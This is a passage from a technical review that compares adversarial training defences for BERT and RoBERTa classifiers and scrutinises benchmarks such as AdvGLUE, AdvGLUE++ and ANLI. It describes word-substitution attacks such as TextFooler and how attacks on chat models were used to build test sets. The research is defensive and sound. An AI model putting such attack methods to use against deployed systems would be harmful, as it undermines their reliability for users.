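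| A2T | 96.4 | 58.0 | 45.2 | 41.6 | 43.6 | 86.8 | 18.0 | 32.6 | 13.8 | 3.8 |
| InfoBERT | 96.0 | 69.8 | 59.6 | 49.2 | 55.8 | 82.6 | 31.4 | 34.6 | 19.6 | 6.8 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.4 | 73.8 | 54.8 | 52.8 | 51.6 | 84.2 | 26.6 | 32.4 | 16.4 | 3.8 |
| SemRoDe | 95.6 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 85.8 | 37.8 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 28.6 |

Neither embedding-space training nor training on altered text is clearly better. On AG News, FreeLB++ and TextFooler augmentation score within about a point of each other when attacked with TextFooler. On MR, both score close to ordinary training. With 500 texts, chance alone can move a score near 50 percent by about 4 points and a score near 15 percent by about 3.

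SemRoDe, Formento and colleagues' own method, trains on edited text but uses it differently. It adds a penalty on the distance between the model's internal representations of original and edited texts:

$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{label}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\Big\|\mathrm{E}\big[\varphi(h(x))\big]-\mathrm{E}\big[\varphi(h(x'))\big]\Big\|^2$$

Here h(x) is a single vector that pools the model's outputs for a text, x′ is an edited text, and φ is a fixed transformation. The penalty compares the averages for original and edited texts, not individual pairs. It discourages the model from placing edited texts in a separate region, where the final classification layer works badly.

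After training on edits from the same attack, accuracy under TextFooler on MR was 11.8 percent with plain augmentation and 39.0 percent with SemRoDe. How a method uses edited texts can therefore matter more than whether it works on text or embeddings. SemRoDe's penalty may not account for the whole difference, because Formento and colleagues also froze the first 11 layers in SemRoDe but not in the other methods. When they gave the attacker a fuller greedy search, SemRoDe's accuracy fell to 27.4 percent, still well above ordinary BERT's 10.2 percent.

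FreeLB++ also did not have the advantage in computing time that PGD had in Altinisik and colleagues' experiment. The table gives computing time on MR relative to ordinary training, including the time to edit the texts.

| Training | Relative time |
|---|---|
| TextFooler texts added | 2.4 |
| TextFooler texts, equal weight | 3.2 |
| SemRoDe | 3.4 |
| A2T | 9.1 |
| FreeLB++ | 12.7 |
| InfoBERT | 14.8 |

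Formento and colleagues ran 15 search steps for InfoBERT on this dataset, instead of the original three. Embedding-space training takes little compute when the search is short, but it then gives little protection.

### Why the comparisons disagree

In Li and colleagues' benchmark, FreeLB++ beat augmentation under TextFooler by 13 points on AG News and 26 on IMDB. This seems to contradict Altinisik and colleagues' findings. The studies differ in the perturbation radius and number of steps, the datasets, the limits on the attacks, and whether the altered training text came from the same attack used in testing. The results best support radius and steps as the main explanation, with text length affecting how much increasing them helps.

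Li and colleagues' radius test is the most direct evidence. On AG News under TextFooler, PGD scored far below augmentation at a radius of 0.01 but above it at 0.1. FreeLB overtook augmentation only at a radius of 1. Altinisik and colleagues used a radius less than a third of the smallest one in this test.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues found a similar change on IMDB under TextFooler, where augmentation only tied with the original FreeLB and scored 15 points below 30-step FreeLB++. But on SST-2's short sentences, augmentation scored 46.7 percent, about a point above FreeLB++. The 30-step search also gained little on MR in Formento and colleagues' test, which again suggests that a larger search helps mainly on longer texts. Long texts alone are not enough for embedding-space training to do well, though, since Altinisik and colleagues' small-radius PGD did badly on IMDB, which has the longest texts.

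Limits on how many words an attack may change affect the size of the gains more than the ranking of the methods. *TextGrad* (2022), which presents a gradient-based attack on text, reports that TextFooler succeeded against an ordinary BERT on 62.8 percent of SST-2 texts when it could change 15 percent of the words, and on 86.7 percent when it could change 30 percent. FreeLB++ gained 12.8 points over ordinary training under the 15 percent limit used by Zhu, Gu and colleagues, but only 5.4 points, from 11.4 to 16.8 percent, under Formento and colleagues' 30 percent limit. Augmentation did slightly better than FreeLB++ in both tests, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

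On IMDB, the limits on how many words attackers could change may explain more of the conflict. Li and colleagues let attackers change at most 10 percent of the words, while Altinisik and colleagues report no such limit. A tight limit can make the same defence look much more robust, as it did with Li and Qiu's TA-VAT.

Text-trained models benefit from having seen the test attack during training. Formento and colleagues compared FreeLB++ with TextFooler augmentation on BERT and RoBERTa across three datasets, for six comparisons per attack. FreeLB++ did better in two of the six comparisons under TextFooler and in 11 of the 18 under the other three attacks.

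*TextGrad* tested each defence against attacks not used in its training. On SST-2, TextFooler's success rate was 82.8 percent against ordinary BERT, 81.2 after augmentation, 74.3 after PGD and 72.0 after FreeLB. The two embedding-space methods, PGD and FreeLB, had no norm limit. The paper's new attack still succeeded on at least 89 percent of SST-2 texts against every defence. On RTE, TextFooler's success rate among these four models was lowest after PGD, at 56.2 percent, and highest after FreeLB, at 63.4, compared with 59.6 for ordinary BERT.

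But familiarity with the attack cannot explain FreeLB++'s win in Li and colleagues' benchmark. They note that augmentation requires knowing the attack in advance, and FreeLB++ was trained without that knowledge. Online augmentation, which their benchmark did not include, might be a fairer comparison.

### Using both kinds of training together

Zhu, Gu and colleagues combined FreeLB++ with edited texts. They had found that a BERT model trained only on successful attacks scored about 15 percent on ordinary SST-2 sentences, far worse than random guessing. They then undid the last word replacement in each attacked text, so that the original model classified it correctly again. A model trained on these texts scored about 93 percent. They argue that training texts should come close to the decision boundary but not cross it.

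The table shows accuracy on SST-2, in percent.

| Edited training texts | Embedding-space training | Clean | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 92.4 | 38.5 |
| None | FreeLB++ | 93.4 | 47.4 |
| Successful attacks | None | 92.2 | 42.0 |
| Successful attacks | FreeLB++ | 90.9 | 51.5 |
| Last replacement undone | None | 92.7 | 44.4 |
| Last replacement undone | FreeLB++ | 92.7 | 53.8 |

When the added texts were successful attacks, augmentation alone gained 3.5 points under TextBugger, FreeLB++ alone gained 8.9, and the two together gained 13.0. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that edited texts and embedding shifts correct partly different weaknesses. Undoing the last replacement also avoided the loss of clean accuracy. Researchers have since combined text and embedding attacks to train chat models.

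## Results on AdvGLUE and other machine-generated test sets

Rerunning an attack against every defended model takes a lot of computation, and small differences in settings make different teams' results hard to compare. A fixed adversarial test set avoids both problems because its makers alter the texts once and every model is tested on them. Wang, Xu and colleagues introduced one such set, AdvGLUE, in *Adversarial GLUE* (2021). Boxin Wang, the first author, had also led the work on InfoBERT. The team tested SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT on AdvGLUE and concluded that such methods improve robustness only incrementally. The detailed scores are even less favourable, because the gain in average score depends on one small task.

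### From 14 attacks to 4,978 test items

Wang, Xu and colleagues took texts from the development sets of five GLUE tasks: SST-2 (film reviews), QQP (duplicate questions), MNLI and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) and QNLI (whether a passage answers a question). They altered these texts with automatic attacks and added harder items from existing test sets, which gave 14 kinds of attack in all:

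- Five attacks change words. TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack are three of them. SememePSO picks replacements from a database of word meanings, and CompAttack combines the other kinds of replacement.
- Five attacks change sentences. Three of these rearrange the syntax, and two add distractions, such as a random web link or the words "and true is true".
- Four sources supply items that people wrote or built from templates. CheckList tests negation and the order of events, StressTest covers reasoning about numbers, and the rest come from the larger datasets ANLI and AdvSQuAD.

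An automatic attack needs a model to attack. Wang, Xu and colleagues used three stand-ins, or surrogates: a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They then kept an altered text only if it passed four checks:

1. It fooled all three surrogates, although the attack had targeted only one of them.
2. It stayed close to the original. A word-level attack could change at most 15 percent of the words.
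3. At least four of five paid annotators agreed on its label.
4. That label was the same as the original one.

The annotators first had to label at least 17 of 20 practice texts correctly. The table shows the percentage of successful word-level attacks that each check removed.

| Reason for removal | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not fool all the surrogates | 61.5 | 50.7 | 41.4 | 63.6 | 56.0 | 54.6 |
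| Changed too many words | 16.0 | 34.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 | 21.4 | 25.9 |
| Annotators disagreed | 8.1 | 5.7 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| Annotators chose another label | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Total removed | 89.6 | 95.1 | 94.4 | 94.6 | 90.5 | 92.8 |

The AdvGLUE abstract overstates what the annotators found by attributing around 90 percent of the generated examples to changed meaning or to misleading the annotators as well as the models. About 80 percent of the word-level examples never reached the annotators, mostly because they failed to fool a second or third model, which doesn't show that their meaning changed.

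The annotators rejected about 63 percent of the examples they saw, but the share varied by attack. On SST-2 they rejected 63 percent of TextFooler's examples and only 22 percent of TextBugger's, because TextFooler's supposed synonyms often change what a review means and TextBugger's typos seldom do.

Wang, Xu and colleagues did not run these checks on the distractions or the human-written items, which they considered already valid. The finished test set has 4,978 items, about half of them from word-level attacks. Models are trained on the ordinary GLUE data, without any AdvGLUE texts.

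### Average scores

The table shows scores on AdvGLUE for the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, with the average on ordinary GLUE texts for comparison. For MNLI and QQP, it gives the mean of the two scores the benchmark uses.

| Model | Ordinary GLUE | AdvGLUE average | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 | 58.5 | 49.5 | 45.2 | 52.5 | 45.4 |
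| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 | 50.9 | 54.3 | 40.8 | 52.2 | 70.4 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 | 61.7 | 36.6 | 29.6 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.06 | 46.04 | 47.6 | 42.4 | 45.8 | 54.9 | 39.5 |
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 | 33.0 | 27.2 | 27.9 | 39.8 | 40.5 |
| BERT with SMART | 85.70 | 30.29 | 25.2 | 28.4 | 25.1 | 34.6 | 38.2 |

On RoBERTa, SMART raised the average score by 3.50 points (the paper's text gives 3.71, but the scores it reports differ by 3.50). FreeLB raised it by 0.26 points, and InfoBERT lowered it by 4.17. On BERT, SMART lowered the average by 3.39 points, so the direction of its effect depends on the starting model.

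The set-up probably favoured SMART and FreeLB. Wang, Xu and colleagues searched over many settings for SMART and tried every setting in FreeLB's published code, but they trained plain RoBERTa with nearly the same settings on every task. InfoBERT may have had a bad run on RTE, where its accuracy on ordinary pairs was 74.0 percent, against 86.6 for plain RoBERTa. Its ordinary accuracy on the other four tasks was about the same as RoBERTa's. But the poor RTE result accounts for only 1.2 points of InfoBERT's 4.2-point loss on AdvGLUE.

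Choosing a different pretrained model helped more than any of these methods. With ordinary fine-tuning, T5 scored 56.8, ALBERT 59.2 and DeBERTa 60.9. DeBERTa outscored RoBERTa by three times as much as SMART did.

### The effect of RTE on the average

Each of the five tasks counts equally toward the average, although RTE supplies only 304 of the 4,978 items. SMART answered 76 more RTE items correctly than plain RoBERTa, a gain of 25 points. This alone raises the average by 5 points, more than SMART's overall gain.

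On the four tasks other than RTE, plain RoBERTa has the highest average, at 51.4, compared with 49.5 for SMART, 47.7 for InfoBERT and 47.6 for FreeLB.

The RTE gain is also hard to interpret. In 181 of the 304 pairs, the second sentence does not follow from the first, so a model that always answered "does not follow" would score 59.5 percent. Plain RoBERTa scored only 45.4 percent, so SMART and FreeLB may have gained partly by giving the more common answer more often.

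Results on AdvGLUE often vary widely between tasks. FreeLB gained 17 points on RTE and 10 on QNLI but lost 16 on MNLI and 13 on QQP. ELECTRA, another pretrained model, was right on 90 percent of ordinary RTE pairs but only 23 percent of the AdvGLUE ones. The benchmark has one score per method, with no repeated runs, so we don't know how much these differences depend on the random seed.

### Results by type of attack

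The next table gives accuracy for each kind of attack, in percent, for RoBERTa with each kind of training.

| Kind of text | Items | Ordinary | SMART | FreeLB | InfoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 431 | 56.5 | 62.9 | 52.0 | 55.5 |
| TextBugger | 933 | 57.2 | 58.0 | 53.2 | 55.8 |
| BERT-Attack | 324 | 60.5 | 65.1 | 52.9 | 59.0 |
| SememePSO | 496 | 49.8 | 62.7 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
| CompAttack | 362 | 55.9 | 61.4 | 52.2 | 55.5 |
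| Changed syntax | 672 | 50.5 | 55.3 | 50.8 | 44.6 |
| Added distractions | 1,013 | 41.9 | 40.1 | 37.7 | 31.5 |
| CheckList | 303 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 66.9 | 34.3 |
| StressTest | 194 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 42.3 |
| ANLI | 193 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 29.0 | 14.5 |
| AdvSQuAD | 57 | 35.1 | 31.6 | 64.9 | 43.9 |

SMART scored higher than ordinary training on all five word-level attacks, by 6.0 points on average. Most of this gain may come from RTE, which weakens what would otherwise be the best evidence on AdvGLUE that embedding-space training protects against word replacement. Each category score is an average over tasks, so RTE affects these figures too, although it supplies only 168 of the 2,546 word-level items. The CompAttack category has just 23 RTE items, and each moves the category score by almost a full point. If SMART's 25-point gain on RTE was similar under every attack, it accounts for about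 5 of the 6 points.

On BERT, SMART scored lower than ordinary training on four of the five word-level attacks and 0.8 points lower on average, which supports this more sceptical reading.

FreeLB did worse than ordinary training on four of the five word-level attacks, and averaged 3.7 points lower across all five. SMART also beat FreeLB, which is odd because SMART's radius is far smaller. If robustness depended on how many replacements the radius covers, FreeLB should have beaten SMART.

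On the human-written items, by contrast, FreeLB beat ordinary training by 29 points on CheckList, 12 on ANLI and 30 on AdvSQuAD, though it lost by 5 on StressTest. The AdvSQuAD gain is the largest but the least reliable, because the set has only 57 items, of which FreeLB got 37 right and ordinary training 20. The correct answer to every item is also that the passage does not answer the question, so a model that answered "no" more often would score higher without understanding more. On ANLI, FreeLB's 29 percent is still below the 33 percent expected from guessing among three labels.

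The CheckList gain is more convincing because it covers 303 items from three tasks. A typical item is "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying", which a model should label positive. Better generalisation to unfamiliar sentences helps with such an item, which fits the view of FreeLB as a regulariser. Resistance to small shifts around a training text does not obviously help, because the sentence is not a slightly edited review.

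### The choice of surrogates

The first check kept only texts that fooled two kinds of RoBERTa surrogate as well as BERT. A newly fine-tuned RoBERTa will share many of the surrogates' errors, so this selection lowers its score. A differently trained model can score higher on these texts by making different errors, even if it makes just as many errors overall.

Wang, Xu and colleagues answer this objection by noting that ELECTRA, which was trained on different data, scored 41.7 on AdvGLUE, lower than RoBERTa. They conclude that the texts must expose weaknesses that different models share. ELECTRA's result does show that the texts fool other models too, but the selection could still affect some models more than others.

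The possible bias could account for some of SMART's gain on word-level attacks. It also makes FreeLB's result look worse, because FreeLB should have benefited from differing from the surrogates but still scored below plain RoBERTa.

AdvGLUE also shows how much a new random seed can raise accuracy. Its filtering kept only texts that the surrogate models got wrong. When Wang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa again with different seeds and no defence, the new models averaged about 40 and 56 percent accuracy, respectively, on the word-level attacks.

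### InfoBERT's test on TextFooler texts

Wang and colleagues tested InfoBERT on fixed TextFooler texts without such a control. The table also shows their results, in percent accuracy, on the MNLI texts from genres that appear in the training data.

| Tested model | Texts made against | Ordinary | InfoBERT | FreeLB | InfoBERT with FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BERT | 0.0 | 43.5 | 60.0 | 61.3 |
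| RoBERTa | RoBERTa | 24.9 | 50.3 | 49.5 | 56.9 |
| BERT | RoBERTa | 57.0 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 |
| RoBERTa | BERT | 68.1 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 73.2 |

In the first row, FreeLB appears to raise accuracy from 0 to 60 percent. AdvGLUE results suggest that an undefended BERT trained with a new seed might have reached about 40 percent. This estimate is rough, because AdvGLUE covers different tasks and attacks and keeps only texts that fooled several models.

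In the last two rows, where the texts targeted a different model, FreeLB added 7.0 points for BERT and 2.2 for RoBERTa, InfoBERT's own terms added 0.2 and 1.7, and the combination added 8.6 and 5.1. With about 1,000 texts, a difference of 2 points could be due to chance, so the evidence for FreeLB is reasonable on BERT and weak on RoBERTa. On AdvGLUE's TextFooler items, RoBERTa scored 4.6 points lower with FreeLB than without it, and 1.1 points lower with InfoBERT. The RoBERTa results on fixed TextFooler texts are therefore consistent with anything from a small gain to a small loss.

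### CreAT

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, offer an explanation for such uneven results. They found that the usual shifts can make BERT's final classification layer misclassify an input while hardly changing the output of the encoder, the layers below it. On the reasoning test HellaSwag, adversarial shifts changed the encoder's output no more than random noise did, and adversarial training lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.4 points. On MNLI and SST-2, the shifts changed the encoder's output much more, and adversarial training raised accuracy by about a point.

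Their method, CreAT, searches for a shift that does both kinds of damage:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_F\le\epsilon}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),y\big)-\tau\cos\big(h_\theta(X),\,h_\theta(X+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here h is the encoder's output, cos is the cosine similarity between the outputs with and without the shift, and τ sets how much that similarity matters. With τ = 0, the search is ordinary PGD. Training then gives equal weight to the losses on the original and shifted embeddings.

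For AdvGLUE, Wu and colleagues applied CreAT during pretraining, as had been done with ALUM, and then fine-tuned normally. They tested the smaller BERT on AdvGLUE's public development set of 738 items and averaged the results over five runs.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 35.4 |
| 100,000 more steps of ordinary pretraining | 36.4 |
| FreeLB in fine-tuning | 37.6 |
| 100,000 more steps of pretraining with CreAT | 39.1 |

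CreAT should be compared with a BERT that had equally long ordinary pretraining, and against that baseline CreAT's gain is 2.7 points instead of 3.7. On RTE, that BERT scored slightly higher than CreAT, 45.9 percent against 45.2 percent.

FreeLB's 2.2-point gain again comes mostly from two tasks, QNLI and RTE. Its score rose by about 5 points on each and fell slightly on SST-2. The RTE gain amounts to four of 81 items.

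Wu and colleagues also applied CreAT to DeBERTa, and the resulting model took first place on AdvGLUE's official leaderboard in March 2022 with a score of 62.49. Most of its lead over the RoBERTa models with SMART and FreeLB, which scored 53.7 and 50.5, comes from DeBERTa itself. Ordinary DeBERTa scored 60.86, so CreAT added 1.6 points. Wu and colleagues report a gain of 2.0 points, from 59.1 to 61.1, because they average seven scores, while the leaderboard averages five tasks.

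Even the 1.6-point gain may be overstated, because the DeBERTa comparison has no control model with equally long ordinary pretraining, which accounted for 1.0 of the 3.7 points gained on BERT. The effect also varied by task. CreAT raised accuracy by 7.1 points on QQP and 5.6 on SST-2 but lowered it by 6.9 on RTE.

### AdvGLUE++ and chat models

*DecodingTrust* (2023) tested OpenAI's chat models on AdvGLUE without fine-tuning them on its tasks, giving them a short description of each task instead. GPT-4 averaged 78.2 percent, compared with 87.6 percent on the matching original texts, and GPT-3.5 averaged 67.4 percent. Both beat every BERT and RoBERTa model from 2021. Warning the models in the prompt that someone might have altered the text made almost no difference.

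Small edits sometimes changed GPT-4's answers. In one film review, changing "experienced" to "skilled" was enough. The word-level attacks in AdvGLUE succeeded against GPT-4 about 20 percent of the time and the sentence-level ones about 32 percent.

Since the AdvGLUE texts had targeted BERT and RoBERTa, *DecodingTrust* made a new set, AdvGLUE++, by attacking three open chat models with five word-level attacks: TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-Attack, SememePSO and SemAttack. Because a chat model writes its answer as text, the attacks tried to change the model's probability for each possible answer.

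| Texts made against | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and RoBERTa (AdvGLUE) | 78.2 | 67.4 |
| StableVicuna | 63.3 | 59.7 |
| Vicuna | 59.0 | 50.4 |
| Alpaca | 55.6 | 49.2 |

Scores on AdvGLUE++ are 8 to 23 points lower than on AdvGLUE. This may be because adversarial texts transfer better when they target a more similar model. But AdvGLUE++ also lacked AdvGLUE's human checks, so more of its labels may be wrong. On the duplicate questions made against Alpaca, GPT-4 agreed with the label only 23 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 25 percent, although guessing would give about 50. One plausible reason is that replacing a word in one of two matching questions often changes its meaning, in which case the models were right and the label was wrong.

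Researchers still use the set. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses its SST-2, QQP and MNLI texts to test whether compressing a language model makes it less robust. It measures robustness by subtracting accuracy on the altered texts from accuracy on the originals.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest set of recent scores, covering 121 language models tested on 576 AdvGLUE items and 38,054 AdvGLUE++ items. A model's robustness score is the mean of its accuracy on the two sets.

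| Model | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 69.8 |
| GPT-4o | 62.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 |

A comparable average for GPT-4 in 2023 would be about 69, so the best of these models are only moderately ahead of it. The comparison is rough because the prompts and the choice of test items differ. GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, scores lower here than GPT-4 did in 2023. Several of the models tested here are the smaller versions in their families, and the scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. If many AdvGLUE++ labels are wrong, a model that judged every text correctly would still score well below 100.

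Scores on these sets can also reflect things other than resistance to edits. Deniz and colleagues found that a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.6, while the original scored 56.9. They attribute the drop to training that makes the model's predictions too sharp, so that a small edit can change them. But random guessing on questions with two or three options would score far higher than 2.6, so the model may often have failed to give an answer in the required form. *DecodingTrust* counted such failures separately.

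These tests compare chat models with one another, not ways of training the same model, so they give no direct evidence about embedding-space training. The AdvGLUE test set, hidden for more than two years, also became public with its labels in January 2024, so models trained since then may have seen the answers.

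## Results on human-written adversarial tests and shifted data

Most AdvGLUE items are machine-made alterations of existing texts. Other tests are hard because they use new material written by people or texts from a different source than the training data. The SMART, ALUM and InfoBERT papers relied heavily on these other tests to support their claims of robustness.

A gain on these tests needs a different explanation from a gain under word replacement. The ball around an existing text does not contain a newly written sentence, which has no original to be close to, or a passage with an added sentence, which has more tokens than the original. The argument about how much of the embedding space the training covers therefore does not apply directly.

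### How people wrote ANLI

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a short passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Paid writers received a passage and a target label and wrote a statement to fit. After each attempt they saw a model's label probabilities, and they kept trying until that model was wrong, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. Other people then checked the label.

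One passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The writer's statement, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat," contradicts this, but the model classified it as following from the passage.

In round 1, the writers tried to fool a BERT-large model trained on SNLI and MNLI. In rounds 2 and 3, they tried to fool groups of RoBERTa models that were also trained on data from the earlier rounds. Round 3 added news, fiction, speech and how-to guides to the Wikipedia passages. The test set has 1,000 items from each of the first two rounds and 1,200 from the third, all of which the model in use at the time misclassified. The three labels are equally common, so random guessing gives 33 percent accuracy.

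Nie and colleagues examined 500 development items from each round of ANLI and found that 58 percent required outside knowledge or reasoning about facts, and 27 percent required reasoning about numbers. Only 22 percent depended on word meanings such as synonyms and antonyms. ANLI therefore tests mostly different skills from a synonym attack.

### Gains on ANLI by round

The table gives test accuracy in percent for models trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER (claims paired with evidence) and ANLI's own training data.

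| Model | Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Ordinary | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 55.0 |
| | SMART | 72.4 | 49.8 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| | ALUM | 72.3 | 52.1 | 48.4 | 57.0 |
| | FreeLB | 73.3 | 50.5 | 46.8 | 56.2 |
| | InfoBERT | 73.9 | 50.8 | 48.8 | 57.3 |
| | InfoBERT with FreeLB | 75.5 | 51.4 | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| BERT-large | Ordinary | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 49.3 |
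| | FreeLB | 60.3 | 46.8 | 44.8 | 50.2 |
| | InfoBERT | 60.0 | 46.9 | 44.8 | 50.2 |
| | InfoBERT with FreeLB | 63.3 | 48.7 | 43.2 | 51.2 |
| BERT-base | Ordinary | 55.1 | 45.0 | 43.1 | 47.4 |
| | Ordinary, longer pretraining | 57.7 | 43.7 | 43.0 | 47.8 |
| | ALUM | 61.3 | 45.9 | 44.3 | 50.1 |

On RoBERTa, SMART and ALUM each gain about 2 points, much less than their developers reported. Jiang and colleagues report a gain of 7.4 points on the test set, and Liu and colleagues report 7.3. Both subtract 49.7, which is RoBERTa's score on only the test items by writers whose work never appears in the training data. Nie and colleagues give 53.7 for the whole test, but their scores for the three rounds average 55.0 when weighted by round size, and the table uses that figure. A score near 50 percent on 3,200 items is uncertain by about 1.7 points. The SMART and ALUM teams also took their RoBERTa baseline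 from Nie and colleagues instead of training their own.

ALUM's result on BERT-base is better controlled. Longer ordinary pretraining adds 0.4 points and ALUM adds another 2.3. Wang and colleagues list this ALUM score beside their own BERT-large results, and the comparison makes ALUM look weaker than it is.

The gains also depend on which model the writers tried to fool. SMART and ALUM lower RoBERTa's score by about 1.5 points in round 1, where the writers targeted BERT, and raise it by 1 to 6 points in rounds 2 and 3, where they targeted RoBERTa. ALUM's gain on BERT-base is largest in round 1 and smallest in round 3. FreeLB follows roughly the same pattern. As with AdvGLUE's surrogates, some of the gain may come from changing which errors the model makes rather than reducing their number.

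Another weakness of rounds 2 and 3 is that part of a gain of a few points could come from better use of clues in the statements alone. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa with only the statements as input, not the passages. It scored 46.3 percent in round 2 and 42.8 percent in round 3, only 2.6 and 1.6 points below the RoBERTa given both.

### What ANLI's training data adds

Training on ANLI's own data improves ANLI scores far more than any of these methods. RoBERTa-large scored 32.8 percent after training on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, and 55.0 percent when its training data also included ANLI's 163,000 examples. Pretraining also matters more than these methods, since RoBERTa-large scores 5.7 points higher than BERT-large with the same fine-tuning data.

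Wang and colleagues tested models trained only on SNLI and MNLI, which is the fairer test of resistance to an unfamiliar attack. RoBERTa scored 33.2 percent with ordinary training, 34.4 with FreeLB, and 36.2 with InfoBERT, whether or not it included FreeLB. All of these scores are close to chance. InfoBERT's largest gain was in round 3, from 24.8 to 31.1 percent, which is still below chance.

Wang and colleagues' BERT results include a control that was missing from the TextFooler comparison, a separate BERT-large trained with no defence. The BERT-large that the writers worked against scores zero in round 1 by construction. The separate model, trained on the same two datasets, scored 21.8 percent, and FreeLB raised this only to 22.2 percent.

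SMART helped more when there was less training data. With ANLI's data alone, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 51.9 to 56.9 percent. Adding the other three datasets raised ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy by about 3 points, but raised accuracy with SMART by only 0.2. A regulariser would behave this way, because extra data and regularisation both reduce overfitting.

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments on adapting to a new dataset, SMART also added little compared with training on other data. With 549 SNLI training examples, BERT scored 52.5 percent. Training first on several related tasks raised this to 82.1 percent, and adding SMART raised it to 82.7 percent.

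### A distracting sentence in the passage

SQuAD is a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, in which each answer is a phrase from the passage. Jia and Liang made it harder in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) by adding to the passage a sentence that resembles the question but does not contradict the right answer. A model that relies on matching words may take its answer from the added sentence.

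The test has two versions. AddSent counts the worst result across up to five variants of each passage, while AddOneSent uses only one variant. Human F1 fell by 13.1 points on AddSent and 3.4 on AddOneSent. Jia and Liang attribute much of the larger drop to ordinary human error, because several attempts give more chances for a mistake.

The table adds results from *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019), in which Yang, Cui and colleagues combined Miyato and colleagues' one-step shifts, set to 1 percent of the embeddings' length, with virtual adversarial training on unanswerable questions. All scores are F1.

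| Model | Training | SQuAD 1.1 | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Ordinary | 88.5 | 54.0 | 64.8 |
| | Ordinary, longer pretraining | 89.6 | 56.2 | 65.7 |
| | ALUM | 90.8 | 60.4 | 69.8 |
| BERT-large | Ordinary | 91.4 | 61.0 | 71.1 |
| | One-step and virtual | 92.4 | 63.5 | 72.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | Ordinary | 93.5 | 72.9 | 80.6 |
| | ALUM | – | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| | FreeLB | 93.8 | 76.3 | 82.3 |
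| | InfoBERT | 93.5 | 78.5 | 84.6 |
| | InfoBERT with FreeLB | 93.7 | 78.0 | 83.6 |

On BERT-base, ALUM scores 6.4 points higher on AddSent than the original model. Longer pretraining accounts for 2.2 of those points and the adversarial penalty for the other 4.2. On RoBERTa, ALUM gains 3.2 points over Liu and colleagues' own baseline of 72.3, but that comparison doesn't control for the extra pretraining.

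InfoBERT is the clearest case of a gain on hard data without one on ordinary data, as its F1 rises by 5.6 points on AddSent and stays the same on SQuAD. But standard InfoBERT does not train on shifted embeddings, and adding FreeLB to it slightly lowers both adversarial scores. The result is therefore better evidence for InfoBERT's own two terms than for embedding-space training.

ALUM's gains shrink with a stronger model on two other hard tests, SWAG and HellaSwag, which ask a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a scene. On HellaSwag, ALUM beat a BERT-base with longer pretraining by 3.7 points, but it raised RoBERTa-large only from 85.2 to 85.6 percent on the test set. On SWAG, RoBERTa-large rose from 89.9 to 91.0 percent. Fine-tuning with SMART on top of ALUM added 0.7 points on HellaSwag's development set and 1.1 on ANLI's.

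### From one kind of text to another

Even without adversarial items, a test can be harder if its text comes from a different source than the model's training data. Researchers call such text out-of-distribution data, and a model may encounter it in use.

Altinisik and colleagues trained a small BERT on film reviews and tested it on Yelp's business reviews. When trained on IMDB, it scored 91.2 percent on Yelp with ordinary training and 92.1 percent with either embedding-space PGD or the penalty on changes in output. When it was trained on MR, the penalty raised accuracy on MR itself by 1.2 points but lowered the Yelp score, so an improvement on ordinary test data does not guarantee one on new data. Back-translation, which involves no adversary, raised the Yelp score by 0.3 points after training on IMDB and by 0.7 points after training on MR.

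MNLI has two development sets, one from the genres in the training data and one from different genres, so it can be used to measure performance on shifted data. On BERT-base, SMART gained 1.1 points on the training genres and 1.6 on the others. ALUM gained 0.8 and 1.3 points over the model with longer pretraining. Jiang and colleagues infer that SMART reduces the problem of domain shift. If so, the extra benefit on the different genres is about half a point.

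Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) studied the question more systematically in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*. They trained BERT-base on one source or genre, using adversarial perturbations with either a Euclidean or a max-norm limit, and tested it on others. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last three rows use conversations and letters from MNLI.

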